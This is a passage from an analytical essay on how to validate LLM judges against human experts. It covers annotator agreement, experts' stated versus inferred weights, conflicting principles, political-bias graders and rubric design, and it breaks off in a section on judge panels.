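Models and people can be compared on legal philosophy, where informed readers often disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), Zheng, Lee and colleagues had three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions, one majority opinion and one dissent from each of 110 cases. The annotators answered 14 questions about each opinion's outlook, such as whether it leans towards natural law (which ties law to morality) or legal positivism (which treats law as a human creation). They could also choose "Unknown/Hard to Say".

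Pairs of annotators chose the same option 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. Frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Models and annotators agreed most on the same five questions that produced the most agreement among annotators.

Because "hard to say" was an option, the researchers could separate three kinds of disagreement. The model could choose the opposite outlook, choose "hard to say" where the annotator chose an outlook, or choose an outlook where the annotator chose "hard to say". They call the last kind overconfident. They also compared the models' choices on items where all three annotators agreed, where they split two to one, and where each chose a different option.

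This is more informative than a single agreement figure, but, as with forced choices, a split panel doesn't mean that any rater was unsure. Yet one of the study's methods for combining labels records "hard to say" unless all three raters agree. A model that matched that label would be predicting disagreement rather than any person's answer. It would be better to ask a judge separately for its own verdict and for how it expects experts to split.

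The same study shows that models can strongly favour one side of a divided case. Ten models received the facts and the central yes-or-no question, but were not told which justice's answer to predict. They gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, although at least one justice had written a dissent in every case. They may have remembered the rulings, which date from 2005 to 2025. When the models also received a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, they predicted 41% of the dissenting answers correctly, up from 9%, but their accuracy on majority answers fell from 91% to 83%. An LLM judge with the same tendency might mark down a well-argued legal answer because it defends the losing side.

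### Moral reasoning, with and without the clutter

Ethics benchmarks often test whether a model predicts the verdict most people would give. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this is a poor test of reasoning, because a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would also reproduce their mistakes. They instead tested whether models could identify the morally relevant facts, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and recognise what information is missing.

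In the first experiment, members of the public and six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions about 12 short scenarios from published research. Then 590 people recruited online compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The human answers were the best of four to six per scenario, so the models were compared with fairly strong answers.

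The differences were small, however. GPT-4o's largest advantage, in identifying relevant facts, amounts to winning about 58% of comparisons. The raters also didn't agree strongly. On average, 72% of them chose the more popular answer in each comparison, but with 8 to 12 raters, random choices would produce an average of 61% to 64%. Because these are crowd labels, they show which answer laypeople found better, which may differ from the one a moral philosopher would endorse.

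For their second experiment, which also included professional philosophers, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several models then did significantly worse than people at identifying those facts. In the published scenarios, the relevant facts were already singled out, and the models may also have seen some of those scenarios in training.

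The experiments tested models as reasoners, not as judges, and newer models may do better. But a judge also has to pick out the relevant facts. A conversation with a person at risk can run to 20 turns, with the one alarming sentence in the middle of a complaint about work. Researchers who test a judge only on short, tidy cases will probably overestimate how well it handles such conversations.

### How companies checked their political graders

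Both OpenAI and Anthropic use LLM judges to measure political bias in their chatbots. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, lists five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and refusing a political question without good reason. The judge was GPT-5 in its thinking mode. OpenAI refined the judge's instructions over several rounds and used reference responses to check its scores.

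By this measure, the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. But MediaPost quotes OpenAI as saying "even reference responses do not score zero". Either the reference responses contain a little bias or the judge detects bias that isn't there, and in both cases very low scores are hard to interpret. Checking the judge against reference responses also shows only that it applies OpenAI's definition of bias, not that conservatives and progressives would both accept that definition. And since GPT-5 was grading GPT-5 models, the judge may have failed to flag habits it shares with them.

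Anthropic's November 2025 test compares how a chatbot handles matching requests from opposing political sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics (eWeek, *Anthropic*). Claude is supposed to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

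Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Anthropic checked its verdicts against those of two other models and found 92% agreement with GPT-5 and 94% with Claude Opus 4.1. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were much more consistent than people.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they judge political even-handedness well, because they may share a view of it that many people reject. The percentages also overstate agreement, because some of it would occur by chance. Sonnet and Opus had a kappa of 0.76, which corrects for chance. If that figure and the 94% describe the same verdicts, chance agreement was about 75%, probably because the judges called most pairs even-handed. With the same mix of labels, the human graders' 85% would give a kappa of about 0.40. The graders apparently found it hard to agree on which pairs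 were even-handed, which is a reason to find out what they disagreed about before replacing them with a model.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The two judges' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic looked into some of the disagreements and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The overall agreement rate of 92% had hidden the fact that the two judges were applying different standards.

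Comparing the judge with Democrats and Republicans separately would reveal more than comparing it with other models. If it matched 95% of one party's verdicts and 75% of the other's, its average would be a respectable 85%, but it would be closer to one side.

### Whether both parties should have to agree

A developer that recruited raters from both parties would still have to decide whether an answer is fair only when both sides say so. The case for requiring both sides to agree is strongest on questions of value, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, because no expert can settle them and, without outside raters, the developer's own staff decide what counts as neutral. Axios reports that Anthropic concedes there is no agreed definition of political bias.

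The case against requiring support from both parties is strongest on questions of fact. Suppose 90% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's call an answer about the economy fair, while 60% of each group call a second answer fair. Both answers average 60%, but the rule would favour the second. If the first answer had reported an accurate figure that embarrasses one of the parties, the rule would reward leaving the figure out.

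In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered that AI systems bought by the federal government show both "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI's evaluation measures whether ChatGPT avoids endorsing users' politics, not whether it seeks the truth. Anthropic's standard has a similar gap. If one prompt asks for an essay defending a well-supported claim and the paired prompt asks for one defending a false claim, replies of equal depth and quality would score well even if the second misled the reader.

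The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because much of the dispute depends on what the raters are judging. People of either party can say whether a reply took their request seriously, and their verdict is good evidence of whether it did. Someone who checks the sources needs to judge separately whether the reply's figures are right. Lay raters could help with that too, since Pfänder and Altay found that people's politics didn't measurably affect how well they told true news from false. A developer could collect separate scores for accuracy and fair treatment, and require approval from raters of both parties only for fair treatment.

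## Why experts' principles and their labels come apart

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their political graders written standards to follow. A developer can instead collect experts' verdicts on sample answers and build a judge that reproduces them. Even when the same experts supply both the principles and the verdicts, the two judges often give different verdicts, because experts don't always grade the way they say they do. A clinician may say that a chatbot should respect people's autonomy, then repeatedly choose the more cautious of two replies. A judge that follows the stated principle will contradict that clinician's labels.

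### Inferring an expert's weights

Suppose a clinician grades replies on safety, autonomy (how far a reply leaves decisions to the user) and warmth. Researchers can ask how much each quality matters, for example by having the clinician divide 100 points among the three. These are the clinician's stated weights. To see how the clinician grades in practice, the researchers collect overall scores for many replies, score each reply separately on the three qualities, and use regression to find the weights that best predict the overall scores:

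overall score = w₁ × safety + w₂ × autonomy + w₃ × warmth + error

Rescaling these to add up to 100 gives the inferred weights. Say the stated weights are 50/30/20 and the inferred weights are 80/10/10. For reply A below, the stated weights give 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.55.

| | Safety | Autonomy | Warmth | Score with stated weights | Score with inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
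| Reply A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Reply B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Reply B scores higher under the stated weights, but reply A scores higher under the inferred ones. A is 0.3 better on safety and 0.6 worse on each of the other two, so it scores higher overall whenever safety carries more than two-thirds of the weight. A clinician who claims to give safety 50% of the weight but actually gives it 60% would still choose B, so this pair wouldn't reveal the difference.

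The weights also make no difference when one reply is better on everything. John and Edwards (1978) explain in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* that almost any weights give similar results when the qualities are unrelated or tend to rise together. The weights matter when each option is better in some ways and worse in others. To detect a gap between principles and labels, researchers therefore need plenty of pairs like A and B. They also need replies whose autonomy and warmth scores differ, because if the two scores were always equal, as they are here, regression couldn't distinguish weights of 80/10/10 from 80/20/0.

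### How well people describe their own judgements

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, compared the weights people said they used with the weights inferred from their judgments in two tasks. In one, people rated the intelligence of 100 individuals from nine pieces of information about each. A weighted sum of that information correlated with one rater's ratings at 0.95, but this rater's stated weights differed noticeably from the inferred ones for three of the nine items. For another rater, the correlation was lower, at 0.83, but the stated weights closely matched the inferred ones. So a person can grade very predictably without being able to describe the pattern.

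In the other task, a psychologist rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores. The psychologist described elaborate rules in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only when extreme. Hoffman turned these rules into a formula whose results correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88. A simple weighted sum correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.91. The psychologist had also overestimated the importance of the paired scores. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but cautioned that this was a single case.

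A formula that predicts someone's ratings doesn't show how the person reached them. Hoffman called such a formula "paramorphic", borrowing a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. Weights of 80/10/10 might predict a clinician's choices well even if the clinician never weighs anything. The clinician may simply reject every reply that seems risky and then pick the warmest of the rest. (One of the three psychiatrists discussed earlier started from an overall impression of whether a reply could hurt someone.)

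The way researchers calculate inferred weights can also create a gap where none exists. Hoffman's measure divides up the variation in the ratings that the formula predicts:

relative weight = β × r / R²

β is a quality's regression weight once all the qualities are on a common scale, r is that quality's correlation with the ratings, and R is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the ratings. When the qualities are uncorrelated, r equals β, so the measure squares each weight. A clinician who followed weights of 50/30/20 exactly, on qualities that varied equally, would get relative weights of about 66/24/11, so the stated weights would seem to exaggerate the minor qualities. If safety, the quality weighted at 50, varied only a quarter as much as the other two in the sample, its relative weight would fall to about 11%, although the clinician still cared about it most. John and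 Edwards describe a study of two stockbrokers whose stated weights closely matched the weights inferred from the size of each effect. Weights based on shares of variation were more extreme.

Researchers have disagreed about how large the real gap between stated and inferred weights is. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed the early work. John and Edwards associate the early reviews with "serious discrepancies" between the two, but argued in 1978 that the 1971 conclusions no longer held up, if they ever had. They cite many studies in which the two kinds of weights gave similar results.

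Some evidence suggests that experience can make people worse at describing their own judgements. In a 1972 study of stock investments, students' average stated and inferred weights correlated at 0.79, but stockbrokers' correlated at only 0.34. The researchers suspected that the students had recently learned the steps, while the brokers evaluated stocks almost automatically. Similarly, a 1971 study of job preferences found that stated weights predicted inexperienced people's ratings of job descriptions better than inferred weights did (0.67 against 0.41), but inferred weights were better for experienced people (0.80 against 0.62). However, a 1967 study of 45 clinicians and graduate students found that they described their use of a personality test quite accurately.

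Correlation is a crude measure of how closely two sets of weights agree. John and Edwards point out that weights of 99.99/0.01 and 50.01/49.99 correlate perfectly, although the first set gives one quality almost no weight and the second gives the two almost equal weight. For an LLM judge, a more useful measure would be how often the stated and inferred weights lead to different choices of reply.

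### Nine experts and a small model

If experts could fully describe how they grade, their descriptions should help a model imitate them. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts who scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three came from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. After scoring, they filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasons for particular scores.

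The researchers adapted Llama-3.1-8B to each expert with AlphaEdit, a method that makes targeted changes to a model's parameters. With information about the expert's background and a few scored examples, the edited model gave the same score as the expert 29% of the time on average, up from 16% for the original model. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one, reducing the average by about 3 percentage points. Also adding the experts' reasoning about examples left average accuracy about 5 points lower than with background alone.

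Lin and colleagues conclude that written rules don't fully capture expert judgement, which may depend on tacit knowledge. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the model it used, Llama-3.1-8B, may not be able to apply good criteria. It is a small model from 2024, and it did very badly on some qualities. Averaged across experts and stages of editing, it matched only 4% of scores for innovativeness. Random guessing would match 20% on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point scale, so the model must have kept giving scores that the experts rarely gave.

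The editing method may also have failed. Researchers mostly use such methods to change facts stored in a model, such as who holds an office, and grading criteria are very different from such facts. The extra text may have interfered with the edit regardless of its content. The experiment didn't include irrelevant text of the same length or another expert's criteria, either of which would have helped separate these explanations.

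The drop in accuracy is also uncertain. One expert's 13-point fall accounts for almost half of the total. Another expert's accuracy fell by 2.33 points from 23.26%, which is consistent with the model getting one more score wrong out of 43. If criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time.

Timing also matters because the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals. They may have changed their minds in the meantime or invented reasons for scores they had already given. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight.

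An expert who repeats only 37.5% of their own scores can't expect a model to match many more exactly. But even after editing, 42% of the model's scores were at least two points from the expert's, while none of the experts' second scores differed from their first by that much. The experts' inconsistency therefore explains some of the mismatch but not most of the large errors.

In a better test, experts would write their criteria before seeing any proposals, and researchers would put those criteria in the prompt of a much stronger model. The researchers could then compare how accurately the model predicts an expert's labels when given that expert's criteria, another expert's criteria or no criteria. If the expert's own criteria still didn't help, the case for tacit knowledge would be much stronger.

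### When the cases shape the principles

Moral philosophers should be unusually good at applying principles consistently, since they study both the principles and the standard test cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which philosophers see those cases affects their judgments. One principle they studied was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means to an end is not. People often use it to explain why someone might divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but refuse to push a person in front of it.

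The philosophers' verdicts shifted with the order of the cases about as much as other people's did. The order also affected how many of them later endorsed the related general principles. Some may have chosen a principle that fitted the verdicts they had just given. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect of order was no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or among people the researchers had encouraged to consider other versions of the case.

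An expert's principles and labels can match closely even when neither is sound. Suppose the order of the cases influences the expert's labels, and the expert then picks principles to fit them. Researchers who measured only the gap between principles and labels would conclude that the expert was consistent. They would have to give another group of experts the same cases in a different order to discover the order's influence.

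People who build LLM judges also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine industry practitioners who used a tool for turning criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading changed what they thought the criteria should be, which the researchers called "criteria drift". The participants were building software, not judging suicide risk or ethics, but the same could easily happen to a clinician who sees a kind of bad reply for the first time.

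Changing a principle after seeing new cases can improve it, because nobody can list every way a chatbot might fail before reading its replies. The philosophers' changes are more worrying because the order in which they saw two cases is not a reason to accept or reject a principle. Researchers could separate learning from order effects by giving experts the same cases in different random orders. If the experts end up with similar principles, they have probably learned from the cases, but if their principles depend on which case came first, the changes are a source of error.

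### When principles conflict or leave a case open

Experts can also depart from one principle because they are following another. A clinician who endorses both "respect autonomy" and "prevent harm" has to break one whenever the two conflict, and we can't tell which from the endorsements alone.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured which principles take priority when they conflict. They took two collections of paired chatbot replies in which people had chosen the better or safer reply, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, and checked the pairs against 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles conflicted, with some favoring one reply and some the other. In the rest, the principles agreed or none favored either reply.

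For every two principles, the researchers counted how often the human choice sided with each one when they conflicted. They used these counts to give each principle a priority score, much like a chess rating:

probability that c wins over d = 1 / (1 + e^−(priority of c − priority of d))

Two principles with equal scores would each win half of the conflicts between them, and a principle with a one-point lead would win about 73%. No principle won every conflict in Anthropic's data. People sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, so it is not surprising that helpfulness ranked low.

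When no principles conflicted, people also went against them in 28.9% of choices in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles.

Both descriptions are too strong, because the people who chose the replies didn't have this list of principles. Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about harm, and Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles from a separate project. Their definition of agreement is also loose, since the principles count as agreeing even if one favours a reply and the other 20 are neutral. A crowdworker could go against that single principle for a good reason that isn't on the list.

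GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favoured. When the researchers also asked GPT-4o for its overall preference, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but this shows only that its own judgments were consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the agreed principles in 9.3% of its choices on Anthropic's data. When crowdworkers seemed to depart from a principle, they may therefore sometimes have interpreted it differently from GPT-4o. Experts could check this by applying the principles to a sample of reply pairs themselves.

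The human priorities also combine many workers' labels as if they came from one person. If "reject cruelty" wins 70% of its conflicts with "be helpful", each worker may favour it 70% of the time, or 70% of workers may always favour it. The first suggests that workers look at the details of each case, and the second suggests that they hold different values. Because the labels come from crowdworkers, they don't show how clinicians or ethicists would rank the principles.

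A developer who gives an LLM judge an unranked list of principles leaves the ranking to the model, which may order them differently from crowdworkers. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o ranked about 35% of all pairs of principles in the opposite order from the crowdworkers, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 53%.

Ranking the principles wouldn't settle every case. Razeghi argues that someone who applies a principle must also decide which facts matter and how broadly to read it. "Prevent harm" leaves open whether discomfort is a harm, or whether a joke about dying is a sign of risk. More detailed principles can answer some of these questions, but new cases will raise others.

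In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) offer a way to distinguish unclear principles from overlapping ones, which need different fixes. They had five LLMs answer nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences from business documents. The questions belonged to three categories of selling point, and the original task required one category per sentence. If the models often split three to two on a question, its wording may be unclear. If they often answer yes to questions from different categories for the same sentence, the categories overlap.

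The question about mandatory requirements was unclear in this sense. The models split three to two on 38% of the sentences where at least one answered yes, perhaps because "mandatory" could mean required by law, by a contract or by the way a business works. The performance and user-experience categories, by contrast, overlapped. For example, a claim that software frees staff from routine work fits both. Five procurement experts who labelled a sample of the sentences split between these two categories on 37.5% of the relevant sentences, compared with 15% to 17% for the other two pairs.

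The match between the models' overlaps and the experts' disagreements could be partly luck, since there are only three pairs of categories. But the method could show whether clinicians disagree over what "respects autonomy" means or over how to weigh it against risk. Clearer wording could fix only the first kind of disagreement.

### Telling the explanations apart

A mismatch between a principle and a label could have any of several causes. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the mismatch remains.

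| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The expert grades the same reply differently on different days, and averaging repeated grades shrinks the gap |
| Missing context | The gap shrinks when the expert reads the rest of the conversation |
| Conflicting or incomplete principles | The gap occurs mainly where principles conflict or don't clearly apply, and shrinks when the expert ranks or clarifies them |
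| Later rationalisation | An irrelevant change, such as the order of cases, alters the verdict, and the expert gives a new justification that doesn't mention it |
| Tacit knowledge | The expert repeatedly departs from the principles in the same way, other experts independently do the same, and the departures lead to better outcomes |

Raters' inconsistency limits how well any set of principles could match their labels. In Hoffman's study, raters graded the same people twice. For the first intelligence rater, inconsistency accounted for essentially everything the weighted sum missed. For the second, the weighted sum left about 18% of the consistent variation in the ratings unexplained. That remainder can't be random error. It could come from tacit knowledge or from a rule that a weighted sum can't express, such as ignoring one score unless another is high.

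Repeated grades also help to distinguish a momentary lapse from an opinion that the expert forms on the spot and may form differently next time, a problem described earlier for crowdworkers. But consistent grades don't by themselves show that an expert has tacit knowledge, since a clinician might mark down every informal reply for 20 years out of habit. The evidence would be stronger if other clinicians independently marked down the same replies, and stronger still if users did worse after receiving those replies.

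When researchers can check outcomes, experts' departures from a simple rule are often mostly error. *Man vs Model of Man* reports that, on a diagnostic task, formulas built from clinicians' judgements were generally more accurate than the clinicians. This held when the researchers built a formula from a small set of cases and tested it on new ones. Each formula reproduced how a clinician usually weighed the evidence but left out the occasional departures. If those departures had mostly reflected insight, removing them would have made the diagnoses less accurate.

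That result doesn't rule out tacit knowledge, because the clinicians' usual weights may reflect knowledge they couldn't have stated. It also comes from a task with a correct diagnosis, while on a contested question researchers may have no agreed outcome to check judgments against.

One experiment could test most of the explanations together. Clinicians would write down their principles, grade 60 replies in a random order, and then write down their principles again. A month later they would grade the same replies in a new order, this time seeing the full conversation for half of them. Finally, they would review every reply whose grade conflicted with their principles and say whether they wanted to change the grade, the principle or neither. Each clinician would give only 120 grades, so the experiment would be fairly cheap.

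### LLM judges and their own rubrics

An LLM judge's overall verdict can also be inconsistent with its own scores on individual criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used regression to measure how much of the variation in each judge's overall verdicts its five scores explained.

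| Judge | Share of variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained share as a failure to follow the rubric. But the instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question. A judge could reasonably give correctness most of the weight on a maths problem and give style more weight on a short story, and a regression with one fixed set of weights would count some of that variation as unexplained.

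Changing weights probably can't explain the worst results, though. The researchers found that most of the criterion scores rose and fell almost together, with correlations often above 0.93. If that is also true for individual answers, changing the weights would barely change the verdict, for the reason John and Edwards give. In that case, DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts must have depended largely on something outside its five scores, or on chance.

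A weighted sum doesn't fully explain people's judgments either. It left about 10% and 31% of the variation unexplained for Hoffman's two intelligence raters, so GPT-4o-mini's 26% doesn't look unusual. The comparison is rough because Hoffman used the information that the raters received, while Feuer and colleagues used scores that the judges had produced themselves. You would expect a judge's verdict to follow its own scores more closely than a rater's judgment follows the information they were given.

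These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study also covers only one benchmark, and without expert labels it can't show whether the verdicts or the criterion scores were closer to expert opinion. A judge might have a good reason to lower its overall verdict, such as a serious problem that the rubric doesn't mention. The safest response for a developer is to check a sample of the verdicts that the criterion scores don't explain. If the developer wants the rubric alone to decide the result, a program can calculate the total from the five scores.

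### Whether the principle or the verdict should prevail

When a clinician's stated weights favour reply B and the clinician chooses A, a developer has to decide which one a judge should follow.

One view is that an expert's principle should prevail over their label when the two conflict. People can state a principle publicly, debate it and apply it to everyone in the same way, while a verdict may depend on the expert's tiredness or on the previous case. Simple rules also perform surprisingly well when researchers can check the outcome. In a university admissions example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an equally weighted combination of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements.

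Neither that result nor the earlier one about diagnosis shows that experts' stated principles are best, because the admissions formula used equal weights and the diagnostic formulas used weights inferred from the clinicians' judgements. A 1971 job study that John and Edwards describe offers more direct support. The weights people stated ranked the job they later took first in 18 of 30 cases, compared with 9 for the weights inferred from their ratings. What people say matters to them can therefore be a better guide to their considered choices than a formula based on their ratings. The test was imperfect, though, because employers also influenced who got which job.

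The opposing view is that an expert's label should override the principle, because principles omit exceptions. For example, a principle might be "always point to crisis help". A user writes that a crisis counsellor is on the other line and asks the chatbot to help them explain how they feel. Repeating the hotline number would be useless and might interrupt the call. Most clinicians would probably approve a reply that left it out, and they would be right even if they had never written down the exception.

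But treating every verdict as correct would make experts' mistakes part of the standard. In medicine, researchers can sometimes identify these mistakes. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* explains that when researchers can independently establish a patient's condition, they can compare the weights a doctor uses with the correct ones. Contested questions usually have no independent way to establish the right answer.

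A third view lets principles and verdicts correct each other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that people justify rules of reasoning by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences they accept. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they don't want to give up. John Rawls applied this approach to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. He started from considered judgements, which people make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer, and gave other verdicts less weight.

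The researchers would show the clinician that the principle and the label conflict for replies A and B. The clinician might still prefer A, in which case safety needs more than two-thirds of the weight. Or the clinician might realise that A is too cautious and change the label to B. Alternatively, the principle might need a condition, such as giving autonomy less weight when the user has mentioned a plan for suicide. The researchers would then try the revised principle on new replies.

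Two clinicians could each revise their principles and verdicts until they were consistent and still disagree with each other. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, as the philosophers' order effects show. If the first case a clinician sees influences later verdicts, and those verdicts influence the principle, a different order might have led to a different standard. Presenting the cases in several random orders would reveal this problem, and discussing rival principles might reduce it.

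Even so, mutual revision seems the best of the three approaches for contested questions. It catches the missing exception about the crisis counsellor, which a strict rule would not, and it lets experts withdraw careless verdicts. It takes more of their time, but a developer could save some of it by asking them to reconsider only the cases where their principles and labels clearly conflict, and a random sample of the others.

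If the principles should prevail, a judge that receives only the principles is right to choose B, and its disagreement with the clinician's label should not be scored as an error. The developer must still check that the judge applies the principles correctly. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) found that applying principles can be difficult even for a model whose only task is to follow instructions. Counsellors criticised replies from simulated patients, and an LLM turned their comments into principles for GPT-4 to follow. In pilot tests, 55 of 276 responses fell short of the principles or of normal conversation. Sometimes GPT-4 applied a principle in the wrong situation, for example by reacting hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had given.

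If the clinician's verdicts should prevail, the same judge would need examples of the clinician's grades. Without them, it can't account for the 80% weight the clinician usually gives safety, so a low agreement score may be a poor measure of how well it follows instructions. With them, the developer would have to accept that the judge may copy the clinician's habits along with any tacit knowledge.

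With mutual revision, the developer would have the clinician reconsider the case, preferably before seeing the judge's explanation, and only then count the disagreement against the judge or the clinician. If the clinician still prefers A, the judge's principle needs revising. If the clinician switches to B, the reference label was wrong and the judge's score should rise.

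## Rubrics, panels and statistical corrections

Once experts have settled which principles and labels to keep, a developer has to get an LLM judge to apply them. The usual remedies for the judge's errors are rewriting its rubric, having several judges vote, and correcting its totals with a sample of human labels. Each can help, but the developer still has to decide whose standard counts as correct.

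### One rubric or many criteria

Specific items probably helped the VERA-MH clinicians agree. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested whether they also help LLM judges by comparing five ways of giving a judge its criteria. It used four datasets with human expert scores: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 48 answers to biology questions, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale.

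| Method | How it works | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One prompt contains the whole rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Criteria decomposition | Another model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| List of items | The judge checks one required item at a time | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
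| Prompt optimisation | A program tunes the prompt on invented examples | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The single rubric beat criteria decomposition for all five models on both datasets where the researchers tried it, though for GPT-4.1 the difference on essays was tiny. Checking items one at a time seemed to help the three smaller models on biology, but that could be chance.

The report's headline result, that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, is mostly evidence for using a better model. The figure compares the single rubric on stronger models with the same rubric on weaker ones, not the methods in the table with each other. The 9 points come from the DNA task, where the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, and the 21 to 25 points come from HarmBench, where it was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading.

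Some of the elaborate methods may also have failed because the new prompts made the models give nearly every answer the same score. That would explain why metaprompting gave four of the five models an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on HarmBench, and why prompt optimisation gave four of the five an error of exactly 18.8% on the DNA task. If so, the results show that these particular prompts failed, not that detailed rubrics make judges worse.

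Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with a small pilot group of non-experts who used the same rubrics. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, but only the essay difference was statistically significant. Grading with the model cost less than a thousandth as much.

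These results may not extend to contested questions. The study treated the experts' average as the truth, which makes sense for an essay that trained graders score with a standard rubric, but not for a reply that splits clinicians into two camps. A single score also doesn't show what the camps disagree about, as happened with the psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries. The RAND study is also weak evidence about items that clinicians write themselves, because a model, o4-mini, split the rubric into criteria and a program set the weights using 85 invented answers.

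Clearer criteria also don't settle how much weight each one should get. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined 23 cases in which people compared answers both overall and on separate attributes. Pairs of people agreed on 1,003 of 1,087 attribute comparisons (92%) but on only 246 of 396 overall verdicts (62%). They mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. LLM judges showed a similar pattern, but their attribute figures cover only the roughly 20–25% of comparisons in which both judges consistently favoured one answer.

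Writing the weights into the rubric can make judges agree with each other, but they may still disagree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics that researchers had clarified without using human labels. Across three datasets, including HealthBench, the clarifications increased agreement among five LLM judges but didn't increase the judges' agreement with humans. A possible explanation is that the clarifications resolved ambiguities in ways people wouldn't have chosen. Developers should therefore check every rubric rewrite against expert labels, and not treat rising agreement between judges as progress.

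### Nine judges, about two votes

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, a larger panel mostly repeats them. Suppose n judges are equally accurate and every pair's errors correlate at ρ. Averaging their verdicts leaves (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of the error variance of a single judge, while averaging m independent judges would leave 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

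effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

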